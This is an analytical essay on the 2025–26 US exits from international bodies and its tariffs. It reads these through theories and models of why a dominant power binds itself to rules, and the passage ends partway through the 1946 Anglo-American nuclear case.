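Trump ordered the United States out of the WHO and the Paris climate agreement on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Two weeks later he ordered a review of every international organisation and treaty the country belonged to. *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the review covered nearly 200 organisations and missed its August deadline. In July 2025 the State Department announced that the country would leave UNESCO for the third time.

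The main result of the review was a memorandum of 7 January 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). It lists 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 inside it. It directs government agencies to begin leaving them "as soon as possible", but does not itself complete any exit.

Many of the 66 are not organisations that a state can resign from. The UN list includes the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, part of the UN's own staff, as well as the offices of several special envoys and coordinating groups such as UN Water. For all the UN bodies, the memorandum defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law". Members pay for much of the UN through a single assessed bill, and Secretary-General António Guterres responded that these contributions are a legal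 obligation under the UN Charter, according to IISD's *US Withdraws from 65 International Organizations, UN Agencies*. The United States can stay away from a UN department's meetings, but it cannot lawfully deduct the department's budget from its bill.

The bodies outside the UN include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the Venice Commission (a European panel of constitutional lawyers) and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group. Leaving most of them will change little in the international order.

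The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change is much more important. The Senate approved this treaty in 1992, and only its members can belong to the Paris Agreement. Biden was able to rejoin the Paris Agreement within a month of taking office because the United States had never left the convention. A later president would have to rejoin the convention first, and lawyers disagree about whether that would require a new two-thirds vote in the Senate. This exit could therefore be harder to reverse than any of the others.

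| Body or treaty | Decision to leave | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | 20 January 2025 | Exit took effect on 27 January 2026 |
| World Health Organization | 20 January 2025 | Notice ran out on 22 January 2026; the United States considers itself out but left dues unpaid |
| UNESCO | Announced 22 July 2025 | Still a member; exit due on 31 December 2026 |
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | 7 January 2026 | Still a member, since exit takes a year from formal notice |
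| Green Climate Fund | Announced 8 January 2026 | Treasury has announced withdrawal |
| The other 30 UN bodies on the list | 7 January 2026 | Agencies under orders to stop taking part and paying; still a member of the UN |
| International Labour Organization | None | Member |
| World Trade Organization | None | Member, still blocking appointments |

The list also omits the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, where the United States has more influence than any other member. It includes four of the UN's five regional economic commissions but not the one for Europe.

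The International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets standards on working conditions, is an interesting omission because the United States has left it before. Jimmy Carter took the country out in 1977, complaining of political bias, and it returned in 1980. (Schaefer credits Ronald Reagan with the return, but Reagan was not yet president.) Schaefer, a critic of much of the UN system, considers the ILO useful but not vital. It sets minimum standards that foreign competitors should meet, and in 2026 it criticised China's treatment of the Uyghurs unusually strongly. He says the ILO and many other large bodies do not know whether the United States will stay or fund them. But in 2025 the administration asked the ILO's head about installing an American of its choice as deputy, which it would have had little reason to do if it had already decided to leave. According to the memorandum, the president's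 review is still going on, so more exits could follow.

### Tariffs and the courts

The tariffs affect a more central part of the order than most of the exits do. Each WTO member has promised not to raise its tariffs above agreed ceilings and, with some exceptions, to charge all other members the same rate. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs that exceeded the American ceilings and varied by country.

York and Durante, who track tariffs for the Tax Foundation, a Washington research group, count more than 50 changes to tariff policy between January 2025 and September 2026. The average American tariff, weighted by the value of imports, was 1.5 percent in 2022. They estimate that it reached 14.9 percent just before the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 and was 11.7 percent under the measures of that summer. Importers pay a lower rate in practice, partly because they buy less of the most heavily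 taxed goods. Customs revenue was 7.7 percent of the value of imported goods in 2025, the highest share since 1947.

The administration has had to change the legal basis of the tariffs repeatedly.

| Legal basis | Tariffs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers act of 1977 | 10 to 50 percent on nearly all partners | Supreme Court struck them down on 20 February 2026 |
| Section 122 (balance-of-payments problems) | 10 percent on nearly all partners | Expired on 24 July 2026, after the trade court had ruled against them |
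| Section 232 (national security) | Steel, cars, timber, medicines and other goods | In force, some since March 2025 |
| Section 301 (unfair practices): Brazil | 25 percent | In force since 22 July 2026 |
| Section 301: forced labour | 10 or 12.5 percent on 60 partners | In force since 24 July 2026; under challenge in the trade court |
| Section 301: excess industrial capacity | 10 to 20 percent on most of 14 economies, more for some without a deal | Proposed on 25 November 2026 |

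The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump’s Emergency Power Tariffs*) that the 1977 act does not authorise the president to impose any tariffs. At their peak, these tariffs had reached 145 percent on some Chinese goods, according to the American Society of International Law. The government has begun refunding the money, and refunds sped up so much in May that they exceeded the customs duties it collected. It is still contesting an order to repay every importer, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*.

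Four days after the ruling, new tariffs took effect under Section 122, which allows them for only 150 days. The Court of International Trade ruled against those too, and the government's appeal continued after they expired in July. The forced-labour tariffs replaced them on the day they expired. Small businesses, including a spice importer and a watch importer, are challenging the replacement tariffs. They argue that the administration never properly made its case against dozens of countries, according to News From The States' *Trump used impossible foreign labor standards as tariff workaround, small businesses say* (2026).

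These American courts were deciding whether Congress had given the president the power to impose the tariffs, not whether the tariffs break WTO rules. American law constrained the president a good deal in 2026, but the same courts would uphold a tariff that Congress had clearly authorised, even if it breached America's promises to other countries.

Brazil is trying to test those promises at the WTO. On 24 November 2026 it asked for a panel to rule on the 25 percent US tariff on Brazilian goods and on the 12.5 percent forced-labour tariff they also face. The United States objected, which a defendant may do once. If Brazil asks again, it will almost certainly get its panel. But if the United States loses, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

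The day after Brazil's request, Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, announced findings of excess industrial capacity against China, the European Union, Japan, India and ten other economies. According to China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026), he proposed a tariff on Vietnam of 20 percent if it reaches a trade agreement with Washington and up to 35 percent if it does not. India's rate would be 17 percent with an agreement and up to 25 percent without one. The tariffs are due to take effect early in 2027, according to MPR News' *China and other U.S. trading partners hit back* (2026).

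### The administration's case

The administration defends these changes on grounds of sovereignty, cost and unfair burdens. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) describes the 66 bodies as contrary to American security, prosperity or sovereignty. According to ASIL's summary of his statement, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called them redundant, mismanaged or ineffective, or said they pursued agendas at odds with American interests. On trade, Greer argues that leaders from Biden to Emmanuel Macron and Xi Jinping have acknowledged the problem of industrial overcapacity since 2016, but that declarations at the G7, the G20 and the WTO have changed nothing.

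The National Security Strategy of December 2025 makes sovereignty a general principle. It treats the nation-state as the basic unit of world politics, opposes transnational organisations that weaken it, and calls for their reform. The first Trump administration's 2017 strategy called China and Russia revisionist powers and said the United States must lead in the bodies that shape international rules. Neither document has legal force, but the tone clearly changed between them.

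Much of the record fits the administration's account. The United States has not left the financial institutions or NATO, as one would expect if the government were judging organizations by their usefulness to the country. Many of the 66 organizations do work on climate, gender or development that the administration openly opposes. Its trade complaints also have some basis, since other governments share its concern about overcapacity and some had shared its complaints about the Appellate Body.

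The argument from cost is weaker, because leaving a lead and zinc study group cannot save much. The argument from unfair burdens does not easily explain why Brazil faces two sets of special tariffs, since the United States has for years sold more to Brazil than it has bought. The principle of sovereignty seems to apply mainly to the United States. *The Predatory Hegemon* (2026), an essay by the Harvard international relations scholar Stephen Walt, quotes the 2025 strategy's aim of "cultivating resistance to Europe's current trajectory within European nations". That aim is hard to reconcile with leaving other nations to govern themselves. The strategy also claims a special American role in the Western Hemisphere, under what it calls a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century warning to European powers to stay out of the Americas.

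### Replacement, extraction or continuity

Nadia Schadlow, who led the drafting of the 2017 strategy, argued in 2026 for replacing global institutions. This is more demanding than listing grievances, because the replacements have to do the useful part of the old institutions' work. Such a policy would close some bodies and open others, which would make the United States a reformist dominant power in the full sense.

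The bilateral trade deals fit that description, and so does the Board of Peace, if it grows into a working institution. The refusal to repair the Appellate Body also fits, though after seven years the United States has put no other court in its place. The January 2026 list fits badly. It includes the Global Counterterrorism Forum, which the United States helped found in 2011, and an Asian agreement against piracy, and the memorandum names no successor to either. Both are small, practical groups of willing states, the kind that critics of large global institutions usually recommend instead.

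Walt interprets the change in US policy as extraction, while others interpret it as retreat or reform. He defines a predatory hegemon as a dominant power that tries to gain more than its partner from every dealing. It would rather gain at its partner's expense than accept a deal in which both gain but the partner gains more. All great powers press their rivals hard, but on Walt's account a predatory hegemon treats its allies the same way, so it dislikes any rule that would limit what it can take from them.

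Walt's examples are mostly from 2025. In July, the European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal to try to keep American support for Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised investments in return for lower tariffs. When the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, was about to approve a charge on ships' emissions, the Trump administration threatened supporters of the charge with tariffs and sanctions, and the members postponed the vote for a year. Walt also includes Trump's demand for Greenland, which belongs to an ally, and the 40 percent tariff on Brazil, which failed to win a pardon for its former president, Jair Bolsonaro.

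Walt's reading explains the tariffs better than any other. A retreating power would have no reason to fight over a shipping rule or to offer India one rate with a deal and another without. The two-rate offers came months after his essay and are what it would predict, although an ordinary hard bargainer might make them too. After each defeat in court, the administration looked for a new legal basis and kept its leverage, which also fits his reading.

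His argument explains the 66 exits much less well. The United States has nothing to extract from the International Cotton Advisory Committee, and the administration has not returned to most of these bodies to demand better terms. Its conduct in climate and development looks more like retreat or ideological dislike. The United States seems to be revising the trading order while abandoning parts of the UN, so a single label for its whole foreign policy would probably leave out one or the other.

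Earlier presidents did much of this too. Carter left the ILO, Reagan left UNESCO, and Congress held back UN dues under Bill Clinton. Walt himself recalls that Richard Nixon took the dollar off gold in 1971, ending the monetary system the United States had designed, and that Dwight Eisenhower pressed Britain and France hard over Suez in 1956. George H. W. Bush invaded Panama in 1989 and had its ruler, Manuel Noriega, tried in Florida, a precedent for the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, which Walt cites as a sign of contempt for international norms. Obama cast the first of the vetoes that emptied the Appellate Body, and Biden continued them.

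The United States has used these methods before, but on a smaller scale. Average tariffs are now several times higher than in 2022, and a single memorandum in January 2026 ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies. The demand for an ally's territory has no parallel among recent presidents. In earlier disputes, the other members knew roughly what would satisfy the United States. Carter wanted the ILO to become less political, and the first Trump administration wanted different postal rates. Once satisfied, the United States rejoined the ILO and stayed in the Universal Postal Union. The 2026 memorandum sets no conditions for return to any of the bodies it lists.

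## Why a dominant power accepts rules that bind it

In 1945 the United States could have got much of what it wanted from other countries through pressure alone. Instead, between 1944 and 1951, it led the way in setting up the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO, and signed a security treaty with Japan. These arrangements favoured the United States, but they also put some limits on what it could do.

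### Ikenberry's bargain

The best-known explanation comes from *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2001), which argues that winning a major war gives a state a windfall of power. The winner can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or try to build an order they are willing to support. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment, so a winner that wants a lasting order must convince them that it will do neither. It does this by self-binding, or accepting rules that limit its future use of power. In return, the weaker states accept its leadership and tie themselves to rules that suit it.

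The leader gives up some gains now in exchange for gains that last longer. In *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller), a 2002 exchange of letters about Ikenberry's book, Henry Nau explains why Ikenberry thinks this trade is worthwhile. The leader's postwar advantage will shrink, and rules made at its peak can prolong the benefits. Weaker states have a less obvious reason to agree, because if they also expect the leader to decline, they could wait for better terms. Ikenberry answers that the wider the gap in power, the more they have to fear in the meantime and the more the leader can offer them.

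He compares the result to a constitution. A party can accept losing an election because the winner cannot use one victory to take everything for good. Rules between states that "limit the returns to power" similarly reassure weaker states.

The bargain works only if the leader can make a credible commitment, meaning a promise others believe because, when the time comes, the leader will still benefit from keeping it or be unable to break it. Ikenberry thinks democracies are better at this, partly because foreign governments can watch them debate a policy and lobby against it. He compares three settlements. In 1815 Britain proposed binding institutions, but most of the other powers were autocracies, and a general security guarantee failed because they could not commit themselves. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies and a bargain was possible. He blames its failure largely on Woodrow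 Wilson's stubbornness and American mistakes. In 1945 the United States was far more powerful than its partners, the main partners were democracies, and the bargain held.

Ikenberry's three cases can illustrate his argument but hardly test it, especially since he explains one of them mostly by personalities. The bargain of 1945 was also lopsided. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible, and its veto in the Security Council is an obvious example.

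### The realist objection

In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, a 2001 review of the book, Schweller doubted that institutions can bind a dominant power. He argued that an institution that is the tool of a strong state can bind only weaker states, while one that is independent of the strong state lacks the power to bind it. He thought the American alliances had survived the Cold War because the members shared goals and trusted American intentions. On this view, a dominant power restrains itself only while it finds restraint convenient, and partners who rely on the rules for protection are relying on its goodwill.

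In his letter, Robert Jervis agrees that an institution is too weak to stop leaders who decide that their interests require breaking a rule. But by then the institution may already have influenced what they want and which tools they have. He thinks Germany has no nuclear weapons partly because NATO had met many of its needs for security and status decades earlier. Trade rules worked in a similar way. Lower tariffs increased trade, which increased domestic support for it and helped governments agree to the stronger rules of the World Trade Organization. Jervis adds that the United States is powerful and insular enough to resist much of this influence, which is why he finds Schweller more convincing than Ikenberry.

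The American record since 2017 supports Schweller on the narrow point. WTO rules did not stop the United States from leaving the Appellate Body without members or raising tariffs above the ceilings it had promised. There is also some evidence of Jervis's slower process. Decades of open trade helped create the constituency of importers who sued over the 2026 tariffs, although they relied on American law rather than the trade agreements.

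### What a large importer gives up

For tariffs, economists can calculate how strong the temptation to break the rules is. Let *e* be the elasticity of foreign export supply: the percentage by which foreign sellers reduce the quantity they offer when the price they receive falls by 1 percent. A large importer is like a big customer who knows that buying less will bring the price down. If it pays a price *P*, one more unit costs it *P* plus a small price rise on everything else it buys, which together come to

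*P* × (1 + 1 ÷ *e*)

Individual buyers ignore the price rise because each is too small to notice it. A tariff of 1 ÷ *e* makes them take it into account, and gains the country the most if nobody retaliates. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) cites this as a classic textbook result.

Suppose a country imports 30 units of a good at a price of 90 and then imposes a 25 percent tariff. Its buyers now pay 100, foreign sellers receive 80, and imports fall to 20 units. If supply and demand are straight lines, the buyers lose 250 but the treasury collects 400, so the country gains 150. The foreign sellers lose 250, so the world is 100 worse off. The best tariff for the importer is the inverse of the elasticity of foreign supply, which is 4 at the price sellers now receive, so 25 percent is the best rate.

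A small country cannot move the world price, so its best tariff is zero. The countries with the largest markets, which usually include the dominant power, are therefore the most tempted to break a promise of low tariffs. But retaliation can wipe out the gain, so even large countries have a reason to sponsor trade agreements that bind them.

A leading country that wants obedience as well as money may prefer to keep its export prices low. Clayton and colleagues point out that cheap exports discourage other countries from making the same goods, which makes a later threat to cut off supplies more frightening. They suggest that China could therefore find it worthwhile to subsidise its manufacturers.

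### Why partners leave a leader that can take everything

Their paper is mainly about this kind of threat, in which a leader makes foreigners choose between meeting its demands and losing access to something they need. The simplest version of the model concerns financial services such as payment systems. Banks in each country can use the leader's global service, which becomes more useful as more countries use it. They can also use a domestic alternative, which becomes more useful as more of the country's own banks use it.

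1. Every government sets taxes, subsidies and restrictions that steer its own banks towards one service or the other. It cannot change them later.
2. The leader makes each foreign bank a final offer: pay a sum and follow instructions about which services to use, or lose access to the leader's service.
3. Each bank accepts or refuses, and production goes ahead.

A bank accepts only if

*V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀

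A bank accepts the leader's terms only if *V* − *T* ≥ *V*₀, which economists call the participation constraint. *V* is what the bank earns with access to the leader's service, *T* is its payment to the leader, and *V*₀ is its outside option, or what it can get without the service. The leader raises *T* until the bank is only just willing to accept, so the bank ends up with *V*₀ however valuable the service is. The leader also gains if *V*₀ falls, so it presses banks to neglect the home alternative. If other governments did not resist, the world would come to rely on the leader's system more than is efficient.

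Governments anticipate this. Since their banks will end up with the outside option anyway, they do best by making that option as good as possible. Payments through the leader's system do nothing to build up the home system, so in this version of the model each government subsidises its own system and bans the leader's entirely. The leader then has nothing to threaten them with and collects nothing. The other countries lose too, because without the fear of coercion they would have used the global service to some extent. As each country leaves, the service becomes less useful to those that remain, which gives them another reason to leave.

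The outcome changes if the leader can commit, before the other governments choose their policies, to taking only a fixed share of *V*. Each partner then keeps the rest, so its government also wants *V* to be high and lets its banks use the service. Clayton and colleagues prove that the leader does better with a small enough share than with no limit.

Suppose the leader's system is worth 10 a year more to a partner than the partner's own. If the leader is free to take all 10, the partner gains nothing by joining, and its own system would deteriorate while it was a member, so it stays out and the leader gets 0. If a rule limits the leader to 6, the partner joins because it keeps 4, and the leader gets 6.

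This is close to Ikenberry's bargain, but it does not require the leader to be especially benign or its partners to be democracies. The leader limits itself to keep other countries in a system it controls. Frieden (2026), in *Comment*, similarly interprets the institutions of 1945 as a way to assure partners that the United States would not exploit its position too far. Under this argument, a leader can benefit even from a rule that applies only to itself, provided the rule persuades others to stay. This is a response to the common complaint in Washington that some rules constrain the United States more than anyone else.

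Clayton and colleagues say that complete separation is an extreme result. In their more general model, governments move away from the leader but don't always leave altogether. They have no reason to move away if one firm's choices affect neither prices nor other firms' productivity.

Bianchi (2024), in *Discussion of “A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation”*, raised several objections to an earlier version of the 2026 paper, including that leaders usually bargain with governments, which are harder to coerce than individual firms. The 2026 paper includes a variant in which the leader presses governments for political concessions, such as votes at the UN. In that variant, too, the partners stop relying on the leader's goods.

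Bianchi also questioned whether a leader would carry out its threats. In the model, cutting off one tiny bank does not hurt the leader, but cutting off a large economy would hurt the leader's own firms, so the leader probably has less power over big partners than the model implies. His other main doubt was about timing. He thought it more realistic for the leader to move first. But a leader that announces its demands first and cannot change them later has already made the kind of commitment that keeps partners in. The harder problem is how the leader could make such an announcement believable.

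### How much power the United States and China have

Clayton and colleagues also estimate each leader's power over other countries. They measure it by the profits a country's firms would lose if the leader cut them off, after the firms had replaced what they could from other suppliers. The estimates use 2019 trade data and cover the United States and China, first acting alone and then with coalitions of friendly countries. The American coalition includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and the Chinese one includes Russia and Iran.

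| Country under threat | United States alone | American coalition | China alone | Chinese coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 6.5 | 37.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| Singapore | 6.2 | 34.0 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| Mexico | 13.8 | 25.7 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 1.4 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 2.1 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| India | 1.3 | 4.9 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| China | 0.6 | 4.2 | – | – |
| United States | – | – | 1.0 | 1.1 |

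The figures are in log points, which are close to percentages when the losses are small. They measure lost profit, not lost national income. In one version of the model, profits are a fifth of income, so an American cut-off would cost Mexico a little under 3 percent of its income.

Acting alone, the United States has much power over Mexico and Canada but little over India or Vietnam. With its allies, it has several times as much. Much of the difference comes from finance. The American coalition supplies 78 percent of the average country's imported financial services, compared with 22 percent for the United States alone and 5 percent for China, whose power comes almost entirely from goods. When the United States coerces its allies, as it did over tariffs in 2025, it therefore risks losing the cooperation that gives it most of its power over all other countries.

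Power also rises very steeply as a leader approaches complete control of an input. If a leader supplies a share *s* of a country's imports of something and then withholds it, the cost of the remaining imports, for the same usefulness, is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) raised to the power 1 ÷ (*σ* − 1)

where *σ* measures how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. Clayton and colleagues set *σ* at 1.78 for finance, which is hard to replace. At a share of 95 percent, the cost rises about 47-fold. At 85 percent it rises about 11-fold. The leader's share has fallen by only about a tenth, but the supply outside its control has tripled, from 5 percent to 15, and that is what a country under threat has to live on. For ordinary goods, with *σ* at 6, the multipliers are only 1.8 and 1.5. (A country's total loss is much smaller than these multipliers suggest, because its firms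 can also turn to domestic suppliers.)

Russia may be an example. After first invading Ukraine in 2014, it built its own system for messages between banks and began to rely less on Western finance. By one set of estimates, the American coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from about 93 percent to 84 percent, and its financial power over Russia roughly halved. Other data show a much smaller fall, and Clayton and colleagues do not consider the evidence conclusive. The general estimates also depend heavily on *σ*, which is hard to measure. If *σ* were 3 or more for finance, American financial power would be much smaller.

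A leader that controls nearly all of a market therefore loses a lot of power when even a few users leave. A rival system with a tiny market share could take away much of the United States' power over a medium-sized country, without giving the rival's owner similar power over that country.

### The temptation after partners have joined

A limit of 6 helps the leader because partners believe it when they decide whether to join. Once they have joined and let their own systems run down, the leader would gain by ignoring the limit and taking the other 4 as well. It might even take more than 10, since a partner with no working system of its own would give up a lot to keep access. Economists call this a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment it cannot easily undo and the other side then demands better terms.

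Clayton and colleagues' model explains why a leader would want to bind itself, but it assumes that the leader keeps its promise, perhaps through an international organisation. Schweller's objection therefore applies in full. If nothing outside the leader can enforce the limit, the limit lasts only as long as the leader finds it worth keeping.

A dominant power may accept rules that bind it if it expects to deal with the same partners again. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) applies this reasoning to firms, whose suppliers never again deal with a customer that has cheated them. The same reasoning applies to a dominant power whose partners withdraw for good once it breaks a rule.

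Let *c* be what the leader gets in each period from keeping the rule, *d* what it gets in the period when it breaks the rule, and *p* what it gets in every period after that. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight it puts on the next period's payoff compared with this one's. Keeping the rule for ever is worth

*c* + *wc* + *w*²*c* + … = *c* ÷ (1 − *w*)

and breaking it now is worth

*d* + *wp* ÷ (1 − *w*)

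Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) and rearranging shows that keeping the rule is worth at least as much when

*w* ≥ (*d* − *c*) ÷ (*d* − *p*)

The right-hand side is the compliance threshold, the weight on future payoffs at which keeping a rule and breaking it are worth the same to a state. Above that threshold, keeping the rule is worth more. The numerator is the one-time gain from breaking the rule, and the denominator is that gain plus the loss in each later period.

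To continue the example, suppose the leader earns 4 a period on its own, whatever the partner does. It collects another 6 while it keeps to the limit, so *c* is 10. If it takes the partner's whole gain, *d* is 14. The partner then withdraws as far as it can but still pays the leader 2 a period for things it cannot get elsewhere, so *p* is 6. The threshold is (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 6), or 0.5.

| Weight on the next period | Value of keeping the rule | Value of breaking it |
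|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 16.6 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 38 |

A period here lasts as long as partners need to react, which can be many years if they have to build a payment system or a chip industry. This makes a threshold of 0.5 harder to meet than it would be over a single year, since few governments would value next year at half of this one. A government that values each year at 0.9 of the year before gives a weight of about 0.53 to a date six years away and 0.43 to a date eight years away. It would keep the rule if its partners could leave within six years and break it if they needed eight. Partners that can leave quickly are therefore safer from a breach than those that depend on the leader most.

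### What the threshold leaves out

The calculation depends on partners withdrawing after a breach and staying away. They may not, because both sides could gain from resuming cooperation, and each partner may hope that others will build an alternative. The leader can also break a rule gradually, or against only one partner, so that perhaps no single step is serious enough to make anyone leave. Frieden, however, warns that once a network starts to unravel, each departure speeds up the next. The leader's payoff after a breach could then keep falling instead of settling at *p*.

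A larger problem is that the formula treats the dominant power as a single actor with known aims. Frieden doubts that anyone can say how much a government values a geopolitical goal, or even which goals count as national ones. A government's actions are a poor guide to what it values, because they also reflect strategy. Domestic politics matters too, because tariffs and sanctions cost some groups a great deal and benefit others. Nobody can therefore work out the real American threshold.

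Jervis's reply to Schweller gives reason to doubt that the payoffs stay the same while a country keeps the rules. Firms and ministries that have worked within an order for decades lose more when it breaks down, so the country has more to lose by breaking it. Changes in the payoffs can also weaken compliance, since *p* rises if the leader comes to need its partners less, and *c* or the weight it places on the future may fall.

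## When growing advantage makes the rules unnecessary

A dominant power keeps a rule that limits its short-term gains because it would do worse once its partners had withdrawn. This reason weakens as it comes to need them less. In the running example, the leader earns 10 a period while it keeps the rule, 14 in the period when it breaks it and *p* = 6 a period afterwards, so the compliance threshold is 0.5. If *p* rises to 9 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold becomes (14 − 10) ÷ (14 − 9), or 0.8. If *p* rises to 10, the threshold reaches 1, and the rule isn't worth keeping at any weight on the future below 1.

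| Payoff per period after a breach (*p*) | Compliance threshold | Longest time partners can take to react if the leader is to keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.50 | 6.6 years |
| 8 | 0.67 | 3.8 years |
| 9 | 0.80 | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1.00 | None |

The last column assumes that a government values each year at 0.9 of the year before. Few partners could build a payment system or an arms industry in two years, so a leader with a *p* of 9 would have little to fear from most of them.

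A leader that grows stronger does not necessarily become more likely to break the rules. The leader in the example earns 4 a period on its own, and that 4 is part of all three payoffs. If its own economy doubles and it earns 8, the payoffs become 14, 18 and 10, but the threshold is still 0.5. The threshold rises only if the leader's added strength replaces what partners supply or leaves them unable to withhold it. At first the leader loses 4 a period when the partner withdraws. When *p* is 9, it loses only 1, perhaps because it has learned to make the missing goods itself.

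### Bargaining with a state that can act alone

A dominant power that could manage without an agreement can also stay and demand better terms. Voeten's (2001) *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action* models bargaining among states that disagree and can each veto a decision. One of them, a superpower, has an outside option, which is to act alone or with an ally if the others refuse. Voeten finds that this option gets the superpower agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though usually not the one it would like best.

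In a simplified example, policies run from 0, which is no action, to 10, the superpower's ideal. Another permanent member of the Council has an ideal of 2, and each side judges a policy by its distance from its own ideal. If the superpower can't act alone, the other member will veto anything above 4, because it would prefer no action. Now suppose the superpower can act alone at 10, but considers the drawbacks of doing so as bad as a policy 4 steps from its ideal. It will refuse any resolution below 6. The other member expects 10 if the talks fail, so it would rather have anything lower. They might settle at 8, twice the highest level the other member would accept when the superpower couldn't act alone.

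If the superpower grows stronger and would now lose only 2 by acting alone, the possible deals shrink to those between 8 and 10. The other member gets worse terms, but both sides still gain by agreeing. The superpower has a reason to bargain until it would lose nothing by acting alone. Growing advantage therefore often leads to renegotiation, as when the United States won the right to set its own postal rates in 2019 and stayed in the Universal Postal Union.

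The drawbacks of acting alone are partly political. Thompson's *Coercion Through IOs* argues that powerful states take their coercive policies to the Security Council because its involvement gives foreign governments and their publics information about the coercer's intentions. A superpower that skips the Council can expect less support, since others have less reason to believe that its aims are limited.

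Bargaining can still fail in Voeten's model, because doubt about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to unilateral action that everyone wanted to avoid. If the other member in the example thinks acting alone would cost the superpower 9, it may offer only 2. The superpower, whose true cost is 4, then acts alone at 10, and both end up worse off than with a deal at 8.

A leader that renegotiates the rules whenever it gets stronger may also be worse off later. In Ikenberry's account, its partners joined the order because they believed the limits on the leader's power would hold, and each renegotiation gives them less reason to believe that.

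### Why a state without rivals might want more

A dominant power needs a motive to break the rules, even if it would suffer little for doing so. In *The Remaking of a Unipolar World*, Jervis (2006) tried to explain why the United States was behaving like a revolutionary state when no country had a greater stake in the existing order. He thought the only great power in a unipolar world would have both the opportunity and reasons to change the system.

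A dominant power with no rival to contain has the opportunity to reject the order it built, and fear can give it a reason. A leader that has brought order to a large area feels threatened by whatever lies just outside it, and expanding to remove the threat creates a new frontier. Rome never found stable borders, and the British Empire kept expanding in Africa and Asia partly because it could not establish order around its trading posts. For the United States the frontier was ideological, so undemocratic governments anywhere could look dangerous. Jervis thought Americans put terrorism in the same class as the Cold War because the largest threats had gone.

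Jervis also explains why such a state might resist international law, even though powerful states write most of it and it spares them the effort of making others comply. Law applies the same rules to everyone, but the leader does jobs that no other state does. If it claims a right to attack threats before they mature, it can't let other states claim the same right. Jervis doubts that a leader with such ambitions could abide by any rules that didn't cover every emergency in which it might have to act.

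This argument does not fully explain the timing. The United States had no rival after 1991, yet Jervis himself describes its policy until September 2001 as conservative, with interventions meant to reverse shocks such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The lack of a rival was the same before and after the policy changed, so it cannot by itself explain the change. He therefore adds the attacks of 11 September, George W. Bush's religious convictions, and an old American belief that other societies will become liberal democracies once nobody oppresses them. His later article *Unipolarity* also combines the structure of the system with the character of the period, the country and its leaders. Given these other causes, the lack of a rival seems to have allowed the change rather than caused it.

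Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured*, an article from the winter of 2011–12, treats the leader's strategy as a choice, which leaves room for this variation.

| Strategy | Borders, alignments and the balance of power | Wars it makes likelier | American example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive dominance | Keep all three as they are | Leader against weaker states | Most regions, 1990–2001 |
| Offensive dominance | Change at least one in the leader's favour | Leader against weaker states | Middle East, late 2001 to 2005 |
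| Disengagement | Let others change them | Among other states | Africa after 1994 |

Monteiro expects a state that has just become the only great power to choose one of the two kinds of dominance. It inherits alliances from the previous era, and because it faces few constraints, it may be tempted to reshape the system for its own benefit. Later, the cost of its wars and opposition at home may push it towards disengagement.

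Even a dominant power that only defends the status quo can end up in wars, because weaker states that doubt its intentions have no other great power to protect them and may arm themselves. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the 22 years from 1990 to 2011, or 59 percent. Great powers spent 18 percent of their years at war between 1816 and 1945, and 16 percent during the Cold War. But the 59 percent covers only one country and four wars, and Monteiro accepts that the period is too short to test his theory.

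Monteiro's definition of the status quo also leaves out rules and institutions. A dominant power could leave borders, alliances and the ratio of forces unchanged and still discard the trading system. His scheme shows that a sole great power can choose its strategy, but it cannot be used to predict what that power will do to the rules.

### The nuclear cut-off of 1946

In the summer of 1946, the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and had made several promises to share the technology with Britain. This case is a good test of whether advantage leads a state to drop its commitments.

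The British had been just as reluctant to share when they were ahead. As Brown recounts in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, they were unenthusiastic when Franklin Roosevelt proposed a joint project in 1941. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, did not want Britain to be at the mercy of even a trusted neighbour. Within a year the American project had grown far larger than the British one, and American officials became reluctant to share.

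In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, the two countries pooled their work, and each promised not to use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent. At Hyde Park in September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. In November 1945, Harry Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a statement calling for "full and effective cooperation".

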